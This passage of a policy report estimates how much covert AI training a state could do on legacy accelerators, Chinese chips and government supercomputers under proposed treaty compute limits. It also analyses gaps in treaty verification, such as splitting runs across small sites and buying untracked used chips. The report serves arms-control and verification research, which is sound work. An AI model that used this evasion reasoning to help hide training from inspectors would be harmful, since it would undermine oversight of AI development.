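# CPUs, FPGAs, older accelerators and national supercomputers as covert AI training compute

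## What counts as training compute and how a treaty would sort it

Covert training compute is hardware that a party to an AI agreement uses for prohibited training without declaring that use. Since 2023, researchers have drafted several agreements that would cap the size of AI training runs. Most of the drafts rely on tracking AI accelerators, which are data-center chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU, designed mainly for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Much other hardware can do the same arithmetic, usually more slowly. It includes government-owned scientific supercomputers and older accelerators, which stay in service for years after their successors arrive. It also includes large numbers of general-purpose processors (CPUs), field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits owners can reconfigure after purchase, and graphics cards bought by gamers and cryptocurrency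 miners. Whether a state could train a large model on such equipment depends on its speed, how well it works together, and whether inspectors would ever look at it.

### How a training run uses chips

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, arranged in matrices. During training, text is split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converted to numbers, which the chips multiply by one matrix after another to predict the next token. The chips then work backwards through the matrices to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, and the training program adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. A large run repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nearly all of the work is multiplying and adding numbers with a fractional part. Each multiplication or addition is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs a chip does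 per second.

A chip's speed depends on precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits (FP64). Neural networks can work with much less precise numbers, and most training uses 16 bits (FP16 or BF16) or 8 (FP8). On a chip with circuits for both precisions, halving the bits roughly doubles the floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), so a FLOP/s figure means little without the precision.

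Memory is a separate constraint. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. A common training recipe needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips must store the parameter, its latest correction (the gradient) and running averages of earlier corrections. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs 1.6 terabytes, the memory of 20 H100s, before it processes any text. If each chip has less memory, it takes more chips just to hold the model.

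When a model spans many chips, they exchange data over links called the interconnect. Developers usually divide the work in two ways at once. They split single matrices across chips, which must then swap partial results at every layer of the model (tensor parallelism). They also run several copies of the whole model on different text and average the corrections afterwards (data parallelism). Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early design for verifying limits on training, put the links of an H100 at 900 gigabytes per second and those of the RTX 4090, a gaming card, at 64. Shavit regarded this gap as the main difference between data-center and consumer chips. It matters much less for running a finished model, which needs far less communication. He did not consider it an absolute barrier to training, because research at the time already suggested that large runs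 on consumer chips might be possible, though substantially slower and more expensive.

All these frictions lower utilization, the share of a chip's peak FLOP/s that ends up as useful training work. A chip does no useful work while it waits for data from memory or another chip, or while technicians replace a failed machine. The estimates below assume 40% utilization unless someone has measured a particular system. This is slightly more cautious than the 50% assumed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which also assumes FP8 numbers and calls the combination realistic but optimistic. The paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI.

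### Two formulas and a common unit

The first formula gives the size of a run from the model and its data:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. The forward pass takes 2, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as many, which adds 4. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6e24 FLOP (6 × 10²⁴). The rule covers the initial training on text. Reinforcement learning, where a model must also generate its own practice attempts, needs a separate count.

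Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps a public database of AI models, estimated the training compute of ByteDance's Doubao-pro at 2.5e25 FLOP from its parameter count and dataset size. Many developers no longer publish these two figures, which makes estimates rougher. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI worked from a remark that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and its estimate ranges from 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP, almost a factor of ten.

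The second formula starts from the hardware:

compute delivered (FLOP) = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization × seconds

Solved for the number of chips, the equation gives the smallest stock a cheating state would need to finish a run of a given size in a given time. Shavit used it in that form to work out how many chips inspectors must sample. Scher and colleagues used it to justify their limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored clusters. On their assumptions, 16 H100s reach 1e22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 1e24 in two years. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilization, which are also plausible assumptions, the same chips take 18 days and five years, or about 2.5 times as long.

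To compare very different machines one needs a common unit. The H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing power of one H100, taken here as 990 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s. The figure is for "dense" arithmetic, meaning that it leaves out a shortcut by which the chip skips zeros and which roughly doubles the speed in advertisements. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so one H100e at 40% utilization delivers

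990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 31.5 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.25e22 FLOP per year.

A run of 1e24 FLOP then takes 80 H100e for a year, or 160 for six months.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, also counts in H100-equivalents, but it divides each chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by that of the H100. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it understands that 8-bit formats are widely used for running models and for training at the major labs. It adds that the choice rarely matters, because halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's peak speed.

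The choice between counting 16-bit and 8-bit operations can matter for older chips. Suppose a chip does 495 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has no faster circuits for 8-bit numbers. It counts as half an H100 in 16-bit operations but only a quarter in 8-bit operations, because the H100 doubles its speed at 8 bits and the older chip cannot. An 8-bit count can also overstate a chip's usefulness for training. Epoch AI accepts 8-bit integers (INT8) as well as 8-bit floating-point numbers, and some older accelerators are fast only with the integers, which suit running a finished model much better than training one. The count then includes speed that a training run can hardly use. Counting in 16 bits avoids both problems, but it overstates old hardware by up to a factor of two against an H100 that trains in FP8.

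### The reference run

The benchmark for every kind of hardware is a one-year training run of 5e26 FLOP, which takes about 40,000 H100e. That is the size of the run that produced xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI still listed as the largest known training run in September 2026. Its predecessor, Grok-3, from February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's dataset with an estimate above 1e26 FLOP.

The largest known training run may not be the largest that exists. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020, so it is odd for a record to stand for long. Developers may have stopped publishing enough for outsiders to estimate the compute they use. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* also suggests that the large companies have put much of their computing power into experiments with training recipes, which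 they want to settle before they commit to a long run. Either way, 5e26 serves here as a fixed reference point and is probably a poor guide to what the leading companies can do today. A reader who believes the frontier is now five times that size can multiply every chip count by five.

A treaty might also forbid much smaller runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or their verification, four of which set a maximum size for training runs. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 1e24 FLOP, Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban those above 1e25, and both Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre set the limit at 1e27. A run at the highest limit would need about 1,000 times as many chips of the same kind as a run at the lowest, if both took the same time.

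| Training run | FLOP | H100e needed for one year at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring begins, Scher and colleagues | 1e22 | 0.8 |
| Ban, Scher and colleagues | 1e24 | 80 |
| Ban, Al Ramiah and colleagues | 1e25 | 800 |
| Reference run | 5e26 | 40,000 |
| Ban, Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 1e27 | 80,000 |

At the strictest limit, a stock of old hardware that could perform one five-hundredth of the reference run's computation would be enough for a violation. A violation of that size would still matter, because DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art of August 2025, took about 3e24 FLOP. Their draft counts either FP16-equivalent operations or operations in the format the developer used, whichever number is higher, so a state could not lower a run's counted compute by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

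### Locate, exclude, monitor

Inspectors could not watch every computer in a country, so verification proposals begin by sorting them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), another report from MIRI, describes the procedure in the most detail. Inspectors first locate the AI chips through declarations, visits to data centers and records from chip factories. They then exclude equipment that could not support a large training run, based on the type and number of chips in a facility. This reduces the cost of inspections and spares people with personal computers the intrusion. Inspectors monitor only the remaining equipment, and the report discusses doing so through logs of chip activity, repeat runs of declared work on trusted machines, and limits on the data that may flow between groups of chips.

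Scher and Thiergart borrowed the criteria of US export controls to decide which types of chip count. Those criteria consider a chip's total performance, its performance density and whether the seller markets it for data centers. They exclude most CPUs and most graphics processors (GPUs) that are not meant for data centers. The choice of criteria matters more because Scher and Thiergart recommended focusing on chips rather than buildings. More than 80% of the electricity that data centers use goes to work other than AI, so a search of buildings would mostly turn up irrelevant ones. But inspectors who follow chips may never visit a hall full of machines that the criteria exclude. Scher and Thiergart also said that an agreement would benefit from monitoring data center construction.

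Excluding small facilities has its own weakness, which Scher and Thiergart acknowledged in the same report. A state could spread a run that needs 100,000 H100s over 20 sites with 5,000 each and train across all of them. They supposed that this might cost 30% more than using a single site, which a government bent on cheating could easily afford. The size threshold would also have to fall every year. They cited an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three annually, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Hardware that inspectors could reasonably ignore when a treaty took effect might therefore matter a few years later.

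Since the first proposals, most drafts have covered only specialized AI chips. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketched an agreement whose duties apply to "cutting-edge, AI-specialized chips", and the violations it aims to catch involve large numbers of those chips. Shavit also confined his system to specialized data-center chips, but he acknowledged what this left out. Owners already held hundreds of thousands of older accelerators without the security features his system needed, and a state might also train, less efficiently, on chips not designed for it. Together, he wrote, these unmonitored sources set a lower bound on the size of the runs that inspectors can reliably detect. He did not estimate the bound, and he expected the older chips to matter less as newer ones got faster. Scher and colleagues, unlike the others, sort clusters by capacity,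 whatever chips they contain, so their rules also cover supercomputers.

Hardly anyone has studied the excluded part since. Scher and Thiergart left a full analysis of which chips should count as AI chips to future work. They mentioned that someone might pool gaming cards for a training run, but said only that whistleblowers or intelligence services would probably notice. MIRI's *Summary* of their report, published in March 2026, says that most CPUs and non-data-center GPUs are for now "not powerful enough to require monitoring" and that states will have to revisit the matter as algorithms improve. This may well be right, but it concerns the power of individual chips, not the combined power of a great many weak chips held by one state. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten excluded consumer GPUs and CPUs from their study and left it to further research whether such chips could produce violations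 at all. Their finding that monitoring inside declared facilities holds up well even under low limits also depends on excluding older and general-purpose chips, which lack built-in security.

The neglect is understandable, but the problem remains. Sales have grown so fast that, according to Epoch AI, the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of all AI computing power even if no chip ever wore out, and Epoch's own count of Nvidia's sales goes back only to 2022. Shavit objected on ethical grounds to any scheme that polices people's personal computers. But the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world's stock, as Scher and colleagues argue in their case against tracking only newly made chips. Forty thousand H100e of forgotten hardware would be enough for the reference run even if it were a tiny fraction of the global total.

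How useful a given kind of hardware is to a state that wants to train in secret therefore depends on how many units would match the reference run, what limits their use, and who knows where they are. By the second formula, the state would need 400,000 chips with a tenth of the H100's 16-bit speed, if they could hold 40% utilization. Such chips may run short of memory, fast links, suitable precision, software or electricity long before the count reaches 400,000. The manufacturer, a government registry or a power company may know where the units are, or nobody may know.

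## Older data-center accelerators: the V100 and A100 fleets

Nvidia's V100, which went on sale in 2017, was the company's first chip with tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in one step. It can do 125 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, about an eighth of what an H100 does. The A100 followed in 2020 and does 312 trillion, almost a third of the H100's speed. Both are now legacy accelerators, meaning AI accelerators at least two generations behind the newest. Developers have trained large models on both.

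| | V100 | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 |
| 16-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | 125 | 312 | 990 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 16 or 32 | 40 or 80 | 80 |
| Link speed (gigabytes per second) | 300 | 600 | 900 |
| Low-precision formats in the tensor cores | FP16 | FP16, BF16, INT8 | FP16, BF16, INT8, FP8 |
| H100e per chip | 0.13 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Chips for 1e24 FLOP in a year | 630 | 250 | 80 |
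| Chips for the reference run | 317,000 | 127,000 | 40,000 |

The chip counts assume 40% utilization. Memory is a minor obstacle with this many chips. A model with 100 billion parameters needs 1.6 terabytes of memory, which 50 of the larger-memory V100s or 20 of the larger-memory A100s can provide.

The number formats cause more trouble. In FP16, no number can exceed 65,504, and very small ones round to zero. Many gradients are very small, so engineers scale them up before the calculation and back down afterwards, but large runs sometimes still fail. BigScience, an international group of researchers, tried to train a 104-billion-parameter model on V100s, but it diverged beyond recovery, and they suspected FP16 was the cause. For their next model, BLOOM, they used A100s and BF16, which covers a far wider range of numbers at lower precision. A state with only V100s could probably manage with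 FP16, as OpenAI did, but it should expect to lose some time to failed attempts.

### What the two chips have trained

OpenAI trained GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model released in 2020, on V100s in a cluster that Microsoft built. Patterson and colleagues' *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) reports that GPT-3's training took 14.8 days on 10,000 chips. Each chip averaged 24.6 trillion useful FLOP/s, only 20% utilization. At that rate, the reference run would need about 640,000 V100s, twice the number in the table.

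Developers got much more out of the A100. Meta reported training LLaMA-65B at about 380 tokens per second per chip. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 148 trillion FLOP/s, or 47% of the chip's peak. Better software probably explains part of the difference. Fortune (2025) cites analysts at Alpine Macro, a research firm, who think software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. V100 owners can expect fewer such gains because Nvidia dropped support for the chip in version 13 of CUDA, its programming toolkit, in 2025, though older versions still work.

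| Model | Chips | Duration | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 10,000 V100 | 15 days | 3.1e23 |
| BLOOM (2022) | 384 A100 | 3.5 months | 3.9e23 |
| LLaMA-65B (2023) | 2,048 A100 | 21 days | 5.5e23 |
| Falcon-180B (2023) | up to 4,096 A100 | at least 10 weeks | 3.8e24 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 25,000 A100 (unconfirmed) | 90 to 100 days | about 2e25 |

The figures for GPT-4 come from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, and OpenAI has never confirmed them. Falcon-180B is perhaps the most relevant case for a treaty, because its developer, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, belongs to a government. The institute rented the chips from Amazon, and its run was almost four times the limit above which Scher and colleagues would ban training. A run at that limit would take only 250 A100s for a year, a number many universities could supply.

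The reference run needs about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4's training run. At 40% utilization, the 25,000 A100s would deliver about 1e26 FLOP in a full year, a fifth of what the reference run requires. Finishing it in a year would take about 125,000 A100s, and no one is known to have trained a model on that many at once.

### How many Nvidia sold

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 896,000 A100s in 2022 and 2023, after which sales stopped. It also counts 121,000 A800s, a version with slower links that Nvidia made for China after the United States restricted the A100. The total is 1.02 million chips, or 320,000 H100e.

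The V100s and the first A100s are too old for that count. They appear in a different dataset, in which Epoch AI estimated the installed computing power of each Nvidia generation for every quarter from 2017 to the end of 2024. Known clusters accounted for about 20% of Nvidia's data-center revenue, and Epoch AI assumed that the rest came from the same mix of chips. By this method, V100 capacity reached 1.1e20 FLOP/s in 2021, equal to 880,000 chips. A100 capacity was 2.2e20 FLOP/s at the end of that year, equal to about 700,000 chips.

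Both numbers may be too high. For 2022, where the two datasets overlap, the installed-capacity series implies 1.7 million additional A100s, while the sales count gives only 730,000. The sales count is probably more accurate, since the same method gave 4.3 million chips for the H100 generation outside China, close to the 4 million given by Nvidia's chief executive, according to Epoch AI. If the installed-capacity series overstates earlier years by as much as it does 2022, Nvidia sold around 310,000 A100s before 2022 and about 390,000 V100s in all. Total A100 sales, including A800s, would then be between 1.3 and 1.7 million.

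### Failure rates and working life

Nobody has measured the five-year GPU lifespan that people sometimes cite when they doubt that a covert AI project could last. They argue that most GPUs break after about five years of use, so a state that could not buy new ones would soon run out. Epoch AI also assumes an average life of five years in its installed-capacity series, but it got that figure by taking the geometric mean of estimates that ranged from three years to more than nine.

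One end of that range comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 18,688 GPUs, where Ostrouchov and colleagues tracked failures over six years and found one per GPU every 2.9 years on average. The other comes from Meta's training of Llama 3.1, which had 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or one per chip every nine years. Epoch AI points out that many such failures are not fatal and that a chip may be usable again after a restart or repair, so both figures understate how long chips last.

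An AFP report in SpaceDaily gives an annual failure rate of 9%, from Meta's study of Llama. At a constant 9% a year, 62% of the chips would still work after five years even if every failure were permanent, and half would still work after a little more than seven. At Titan's rate, only 18% would survive for five years on the same assumption, but Titan's actual record was better. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke uses Titan's survival curves to report that over 95% of the GPUs in the best-cooled part of the machine survived for three years. After six years, survival there ranged from just over 60% to more than 90%, depending on how close the GPUs sat to the cold air. GPUs higher up in the cabinets did worse.

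Other evidence for long lives is more anecdotal. Titan's successor, Summit, ran more than 27,000 V100s from 2018 to 2024, and Goedecke found no sign that Oak Ridge had bought a second set. The head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server, though Goedecke notes that the company may have a stock of spares. Google has claimed that some of its TPUs were still fully used after eight years.

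However, Shilov, a writer at the technology site Tom's Hardware, reported that an unnamed Google architect estimated that data-center GPUs last one to three years. Goedecke traced the estimate to an anonymous investor's screenshot, apparently of a paid interview, and the architect gave no failure data. Newer chips draw more power and run hotter, which is a better reason for caution about their lifespan. The H100s in Meta's study were also fairly new, so its failure rate may not reflect wear in later years.

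The five-year claim is therefore possible but looks pessimistic, at least for well-cooled chips. It also matters less for a single year-long run than for a hidden program meant to last a decade. At Meta's 9% yearly failure rate, a fleet of 127,000 A100s would lose about 11,000 chips in a year, which a state could cover with spares. The interruptions might be a bigger problem than the lost chips. At one failure per chip every nine years, the fleet would have almost 40 failures a day, compared with five a day for Llama 3.1, and each failure can halt the run until the operators replace the chip and restart from a saved copy.

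Companies mostly retire chips for reasons other than breakage. A depreciation period is a poor guide to how long a chip physically lasts, because it only spreads the purchase price over the years in which the owner expects to profit from the equipment. Amazon lengthened the period for its servers from three years to four in January 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). Five or six years is now common, which *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), considers far too long for hardware with a useful life of one to three years. Nvidia defends four to six years. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) bases its argument on electricity. A data center with a fixed power supply earns more from new chips that do more work per watt, and eventually the old ones no longer earn back the cost of running them. A government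 training a secret model doesn't need its chips to earn money, so it might keep them long after a cloud company would have retired them.

Competition also limits how long developers use a chip at the frontier. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest at the time. For the V100 and four later designs, the median was 3.9 years, with a range from 2.3 to 4.5. Outside the top ten, developers trained notable models on one design 6.5 years after its release. Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025) used the four-year figure in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, a report for the think tank Institute for Progress, to argue that the H100 generation would stay relevant through 2026. They expect developers to move on from later chips sooner, because Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every year. But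 a treaty that stopped new chips or larger training runs would remove the competition that makes old chips obsolete, so the A100 would not fall further behind.

### How many are left

Applying different average lifespans to the sales estimates gives a rough estimate of how many chips still work in October 2026. The calculation uses a standard deviation of 1.5 years for individual lifespans, as Epoch AI does, and assumes that owners kept every working chip.

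| Average life | V100s left | A100s and A800s left | Total H100e | Reference runs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | under 10,000 | 300,000 | 90,000–100,000 | 2.3–2.5 |
| 5 years | 50,000–120,000 | 0.9–1.0 million | 280,000–340,000 | 7–8.5 |
| 9 years | 340,000–780,000 | 1.3–1.7 million | 460,000–640,000 | 11–16 |

V100s hardly matter on their own unless they last much longer than five years. At GPT-3's utilization, even the highest figure of 780,000 V100s would barely be enough for one reference run, and a state would have to collect most of the V100s in the world. Smaller fleets would still be enough to exceed the limits in the stricter treaties. Summit's V100s amounted to about 3,500 H100e, enough for 4e25 FLOP in a year at 40% utilization, which is four times the limit that Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed.

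The A100s are a bigger problem, because enough should remain for at least two reference runs a year even on the shortest estimate of their life. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's AI computing power at more than 15 million H100e, so the surviving V100s and A100s would make up about 2% of it on the five-year assumption. However, Nvidia's customers are spread over many countries, and most surviving A100s are probably still in use at cloud companies, which would notice if a government took them.

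Google's older chips add somewhat to the legacy stock, though they all belong to that one American company. Epoch AI estimates that Google received about 260,000 TPU v4s from the last quarter of 2022 until production ended in 2023. Each does 275 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, so together they equal 73,000 H100e. Epoch AI's 8-bit count is only half that, because the H100 doubles its speed at 8 bits and the TPU v4 doesn't.

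### China's older accelerators

A large legacy stock is easiest to document in China. Nvidia made the A800 for Chinese buyers and sold 121,000 of them before the United States banned that chip too, in October 2023. Those chips equal 38,000 H100e, almost exactly enough for one reference run if they survive and someone can bring them together. Chinese companies also bought A100s before the restrictions of October 2022. According to Epoch AI, China accounted for 19% of Nvidia's data-center sales in the months after the restrictions. If its share of the earlier A100s was similar, it would have another 170,000 to 250,000 chips.

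Huawei rated its first Ascend 910, from 2019, at 256 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, slightly less than an A100. In 2021 Huawei researchers used 2,048 of them to train PanGu-α, a Chinese language model with 200 billion parameters. Nobody seems to have published a good count of these early chips. Epoch AI starts its Huawei estimates in 2024 and thinks the vast majority of Ascends are less than two years old.

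The later Ascend 910B is about as fast as an A100, though published specifications for its 16-bit peak range from 280 to 400 trillion FLOP/s. Epoch AI estimates shipments of 400,000 in 2024 and 200,000 in 2025. At the most common figure of 320 trillion FLOP/s, the two years' shipments equal 194,000 H100e, or almost five reference runs. The 2024 estimate follows several analysts who roughly agree, but the *Financial Times* reported only half as many. Epoch AI (2026) assigns all Ascends to Chinese customers because it has found no evidence of significant sales abroad. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, sold about 135,000 Siyuan 590 chips in the same two years. Reports put that chip at about 80% of an A100's performance, although the 16-bit figure attributed to one of Cambricon's founders is slightly above the A100's.

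These chips perform like older accelerators but were made recently, so most have several working years left, unlike the A100s that Nvidia sold in 2020. Chinese companies are presumably using nearly all of the newer chips. Huawei shipped perhaps 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2025, but each reaches about 0.8 H100e, so they belong with the current accelerators that a treaty would track anyway.

### Resale and missing records

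An owner who no longer wants an old accelerator can move it to lighter work, sell it or scrap it. The lighter work is mostly running trained models, where many slow chips can often replace a few fast ones. Fortune reports that growing demand for running models keeps older chips in use. Small cloud companies still rent out A100s, and some universities run GPUs for six years or more. There appears to be no public count of how many chips are moved to lighter work, sold or scrapped.

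Epoch AI estimates that second-hand chips should make up less than a twelfth of Nvidia's installed computing power if data centers keep a GPU for three years on average and then sell it, because the total grows about 2.3-fold every year. That total was around 4 million H100e at the end of 2024, so the upper limit for second-hand chips was some 330,000 H100e. The true figure is probably much lower, as many owners keep their chips for longer. A government could afford to buy used chips in large numbers. An A100 cost about $10,000 new in 2023, and A100s seem to have lost half their value within two years of release. At $5,000 each, 127,000 A100s would cost around $640 million, not including servers, network equipment and electricity, which costs more per operation than with newer chips.

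Records are best for new chips and get worse each time the chips change owners. Epoch AI can estimate how many chips Nvidia sold, and it can use customs records to estimate where AI chips went, but those records start in 2022, after the V100s and the first A100s had shipped. Its sales data don't track retirements. Its list of clusters tries to, but the researchers say that shutdowns are harder to spot than new clusters, and that they probably count some chips twice when a second owner takes them over. They also focus on sites with at least 1,500 H100e, equivalent to nearly 12,000 V100s or 4,800 A100s, so the 10,000 V100s used for GPT-3 would fall below the threshold.

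## Scientific supercomputers built on GPUs: Frontier, Alps and El Capitan

Scientific supercomputers are much easier to find than second-hand accelerators. Governments own most of the largest ones and like to advertise them, and the TOP500 list has ranked the fastest twice a year since 1993. Most of these machines now get their speed from GPUs much like those in AI data centers. Monitoring how owners use them is the harder problem for a treaty, because a machine bought for climate or physics simulations can also train a language model. Researchers have already done this on Frontier in Tennessee and Alps in Switzerland, and published the results.

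### From the TOP500 ranking to training capacity

A supercomputer's rank depends on how fast it solves a large system of linear equations with 64-bit numbers, a test called High Performance Linpack. Machines differ widely in how much faster they run at the lower precisions used for training. Frontier's peak speed is seven times higher at 16 bits than at 64. The ratio is about 16 for El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, and about 32 for Lux, which opened at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in November 2026. The ranking therefore makes newer machines look weaker for training than they are.

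TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) also gives results for a second test, HPL-MxP, in which a machine does most of the work at lower precision and then refines the answer to 64-bit accuracy. El Capitan runs 9.6 times faster on HPL-MxP than on the ordinary test. LineShine, the Chinese machine that took first place in June 2026, runs only 3.6 times faster because it has CPUs and no accelerators, and it drops to fourth. CHIE-4, owned by the Japanese company SoftBank, ranks only 21st at 64 bits, where Finland's LUMI is almost three times as fast, but it beats LUMI on HPL-MxP by 3.3 exaflop/s to 2.35 (an exaflop/s is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s). The top ten did not change in the November list, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), so the June figures still hold.

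A better estimate of training capacity requires the number of accelerators and the 16-bit peak of each. The ranking gives neither, but one can calculate the number of accelerators from its core counts, which include both CPU cores and GPU compute units. Nvidia's GH200, which combines a CPU with an H100-class GPU, counts as 204 cores, so the 2,121,600 cores listed for Alps correspond to 10,400 chips. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports the full number as 10,752, so the method is accurate to within a few percent. El Capitan uses AMD's MI300A, which counts as 252 cores, so its 11.34 million cores correspond to 45,000 chips.

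| Machine and rank | 64-bit score (exaflop/s) | Accelerators | 16-bit peak of each (trillion FLOP/s) | H100e | Reference runs per year at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan (2) | 1.81 | 45,000 MI300A | 981 | 44,600 | 1.1 |
| Frontier (3) | 1.35 | 37,632 MI250X | 383 | 14,600 | 0.36 |
| Aurora (4) | 1.01 | 63,744 Intel GPU Max | 480–840 | 31,000–54,000 | 0.8–1.4 |
| JUPITER Booster (5) | 1.00 | 23,500 GH200 | 990 | 23,500 | 0.6 |
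| HPC7 (6) | 0.57 | 13,700 MI300A | 981 | 13,600 | 0.34 |
| HPC6 (8) | 0.48 | 13,300 MI250X | 383 | 5,200 | 0.13 |
| Alps (10) | 0.43 | 10,752 GH200 | 990 | 10,800 | 0.27 |
| Lux (14) | 0.22 | over 4,000 MI355X | about 2,500 | 10,100 | 0.25 |

The 16-bit peaks are the manufacturers' figures, except for Lux's, which is derived from the machine's total 8-bit speed. *Comparative Study of Large Language Model Architectures on Frontier* (2024) is the source for Frontier's count, and gives 9,408 nodes (separate computers within the machine) with four cards each. The estimate for Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory, is the least certain. Intel advertises about 52 trillion 64-bit FLOP/s for its GPU, but the 64-bit peak in the ranking works out at about 30 trillion per GPU, presumably because it is based on a lower clock speed. If the 16-bit speed falls in proportion, Aurora has around 31,000 H100e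 rather than 54,000. The table leaves out three machines in the top ten, because LineShine and Japan's Fugaku have no accelerators and Eagle is part of Microsoft's commercial cloud.

Ranking the machines by training capacity instead of 64-bit score changes the order considerably. Frontier's 64-bit score is a third higher than that of Germany's JUPITER, but JUPITER has 60% more training capacity. Lux scores less than half as high as HPC6, an older machine belonging to the Italian energy company Eni, but has about twice its training capacity.

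These supercomputers are all small next to commercial sites. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites Epoch AI's count of 15.8 million H100e in the largest known AI data centers in November 2026. El Capitan would add 0.3% to that total, though on paper it is still big enough for the reference run.

### Models of up to a trillion parameters on Frontier

A machine designed for simulations can reach its theoretical capacity in training only if it can keep its chips busy. Researchers at Oak Ridge tested this on Frontier for models with 22 billion, 175 billion and one trillion parameters (Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2023, *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*). They wanted to find an efficient way to divide the work and did not try to train any of the models to completion.

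Each MI250X card holds two chips that software treats as separate GPUs, so a "GPU" in the study is half a card. Each half has 64 gigabytes of memory and a peak of 191.5 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s. The study estimates that the trillion-parameter model needs at least 14 terabytes of memory before it processes any text, so one copy had to span hundreds of half-cards.

They kept tensor parallelism within the eight half-cards of a single node, where links are several times faster than between nodes. Across nodes they used pipeline parallelism, dividing the model's layers into 64 successive stages and giving each stage to a different node. One copy of the model therefore occupied 8 × 64 = 512 half-cards. The largest test ran six copies on different text, using 3,072 half-cards, or 4% of Frontier.

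A pipeline wastes time at both ends. The last stage has nothing to do until the first piece of text has passed through the other 63, and later the stages fall idle one after another. The ratio of idle time to working time is roughly

(stages − 1) / pieces of text per copy.

With 64 stages and 1,600 pieces, the chips are idle only 4% of the time. But six copies with 1,600 pieces each process almost 20 million tokens between parameter updates, and the largest batch that the researchers knew of in an openly documented model was 16 million. Scaling the same setup to all of Frontier would mean 147 copies and a batch of about 480 million tokens. Batches that large can stop a model from learning properly, which Dash and colleagues regarded as a major challenge to using much of the machine. At a batch of 16 million tokens, each copy would get only about 54 pieces for its 64 stages, and the chips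 would spend more time idle than working. Using fewer stages would reduce the idle time, but each stage would need more memory.

Within these limits the half-cards performed well, reaching 38.4% of their peak with the 22-billion-parameter model, 36.1% with 175 billion and 32.0% with a trillion. Going from 1,024 to 3,072 half-cards did not reduce efficiency as long as the batch grew too, but with a fixed batch the trillion-parameter model lost about 13%.

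The standard training programs are written for Nvidia hardware, so the team had to convert the code, and AMD's developers helped with some essential packages. A faster method of calculating attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to one another, raised training speed by up to 30%. The team also ran an automated search for good settings, in which many runs ran out of memory and crashed before the search found better settings.

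The trillion-parameter test ran for only ten training steps, so the 32% utilization doesn't account for time lost to hardware failures, restarts or maintenance. At the measured speed, the 3,072 half-cards would reach the 1e24 FLOP limit of Scher and colleagues in 62 days. At the same utilization, all of Frontier would need about ten months to train a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens. That run would use 1.2e26 FLOP, about a quarter of the compute of the reference run.

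### Apertus on Alps

ETH Zurich, EPFL (the federal university in Lausanne) and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) spent months in 2025 training Apertus, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, on Alps. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) reports that training used 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages and between 2,048 and 4,096 GH200s. It estimates the training compute at 6.74e24 FLOP, 7% more than the simple formula (6 × parameters × tokens) gives. The estimate is almost seven times the limit of Scher and colleagues, but below the 1e25 FLOP limit of Al Ramiah and colleagues.

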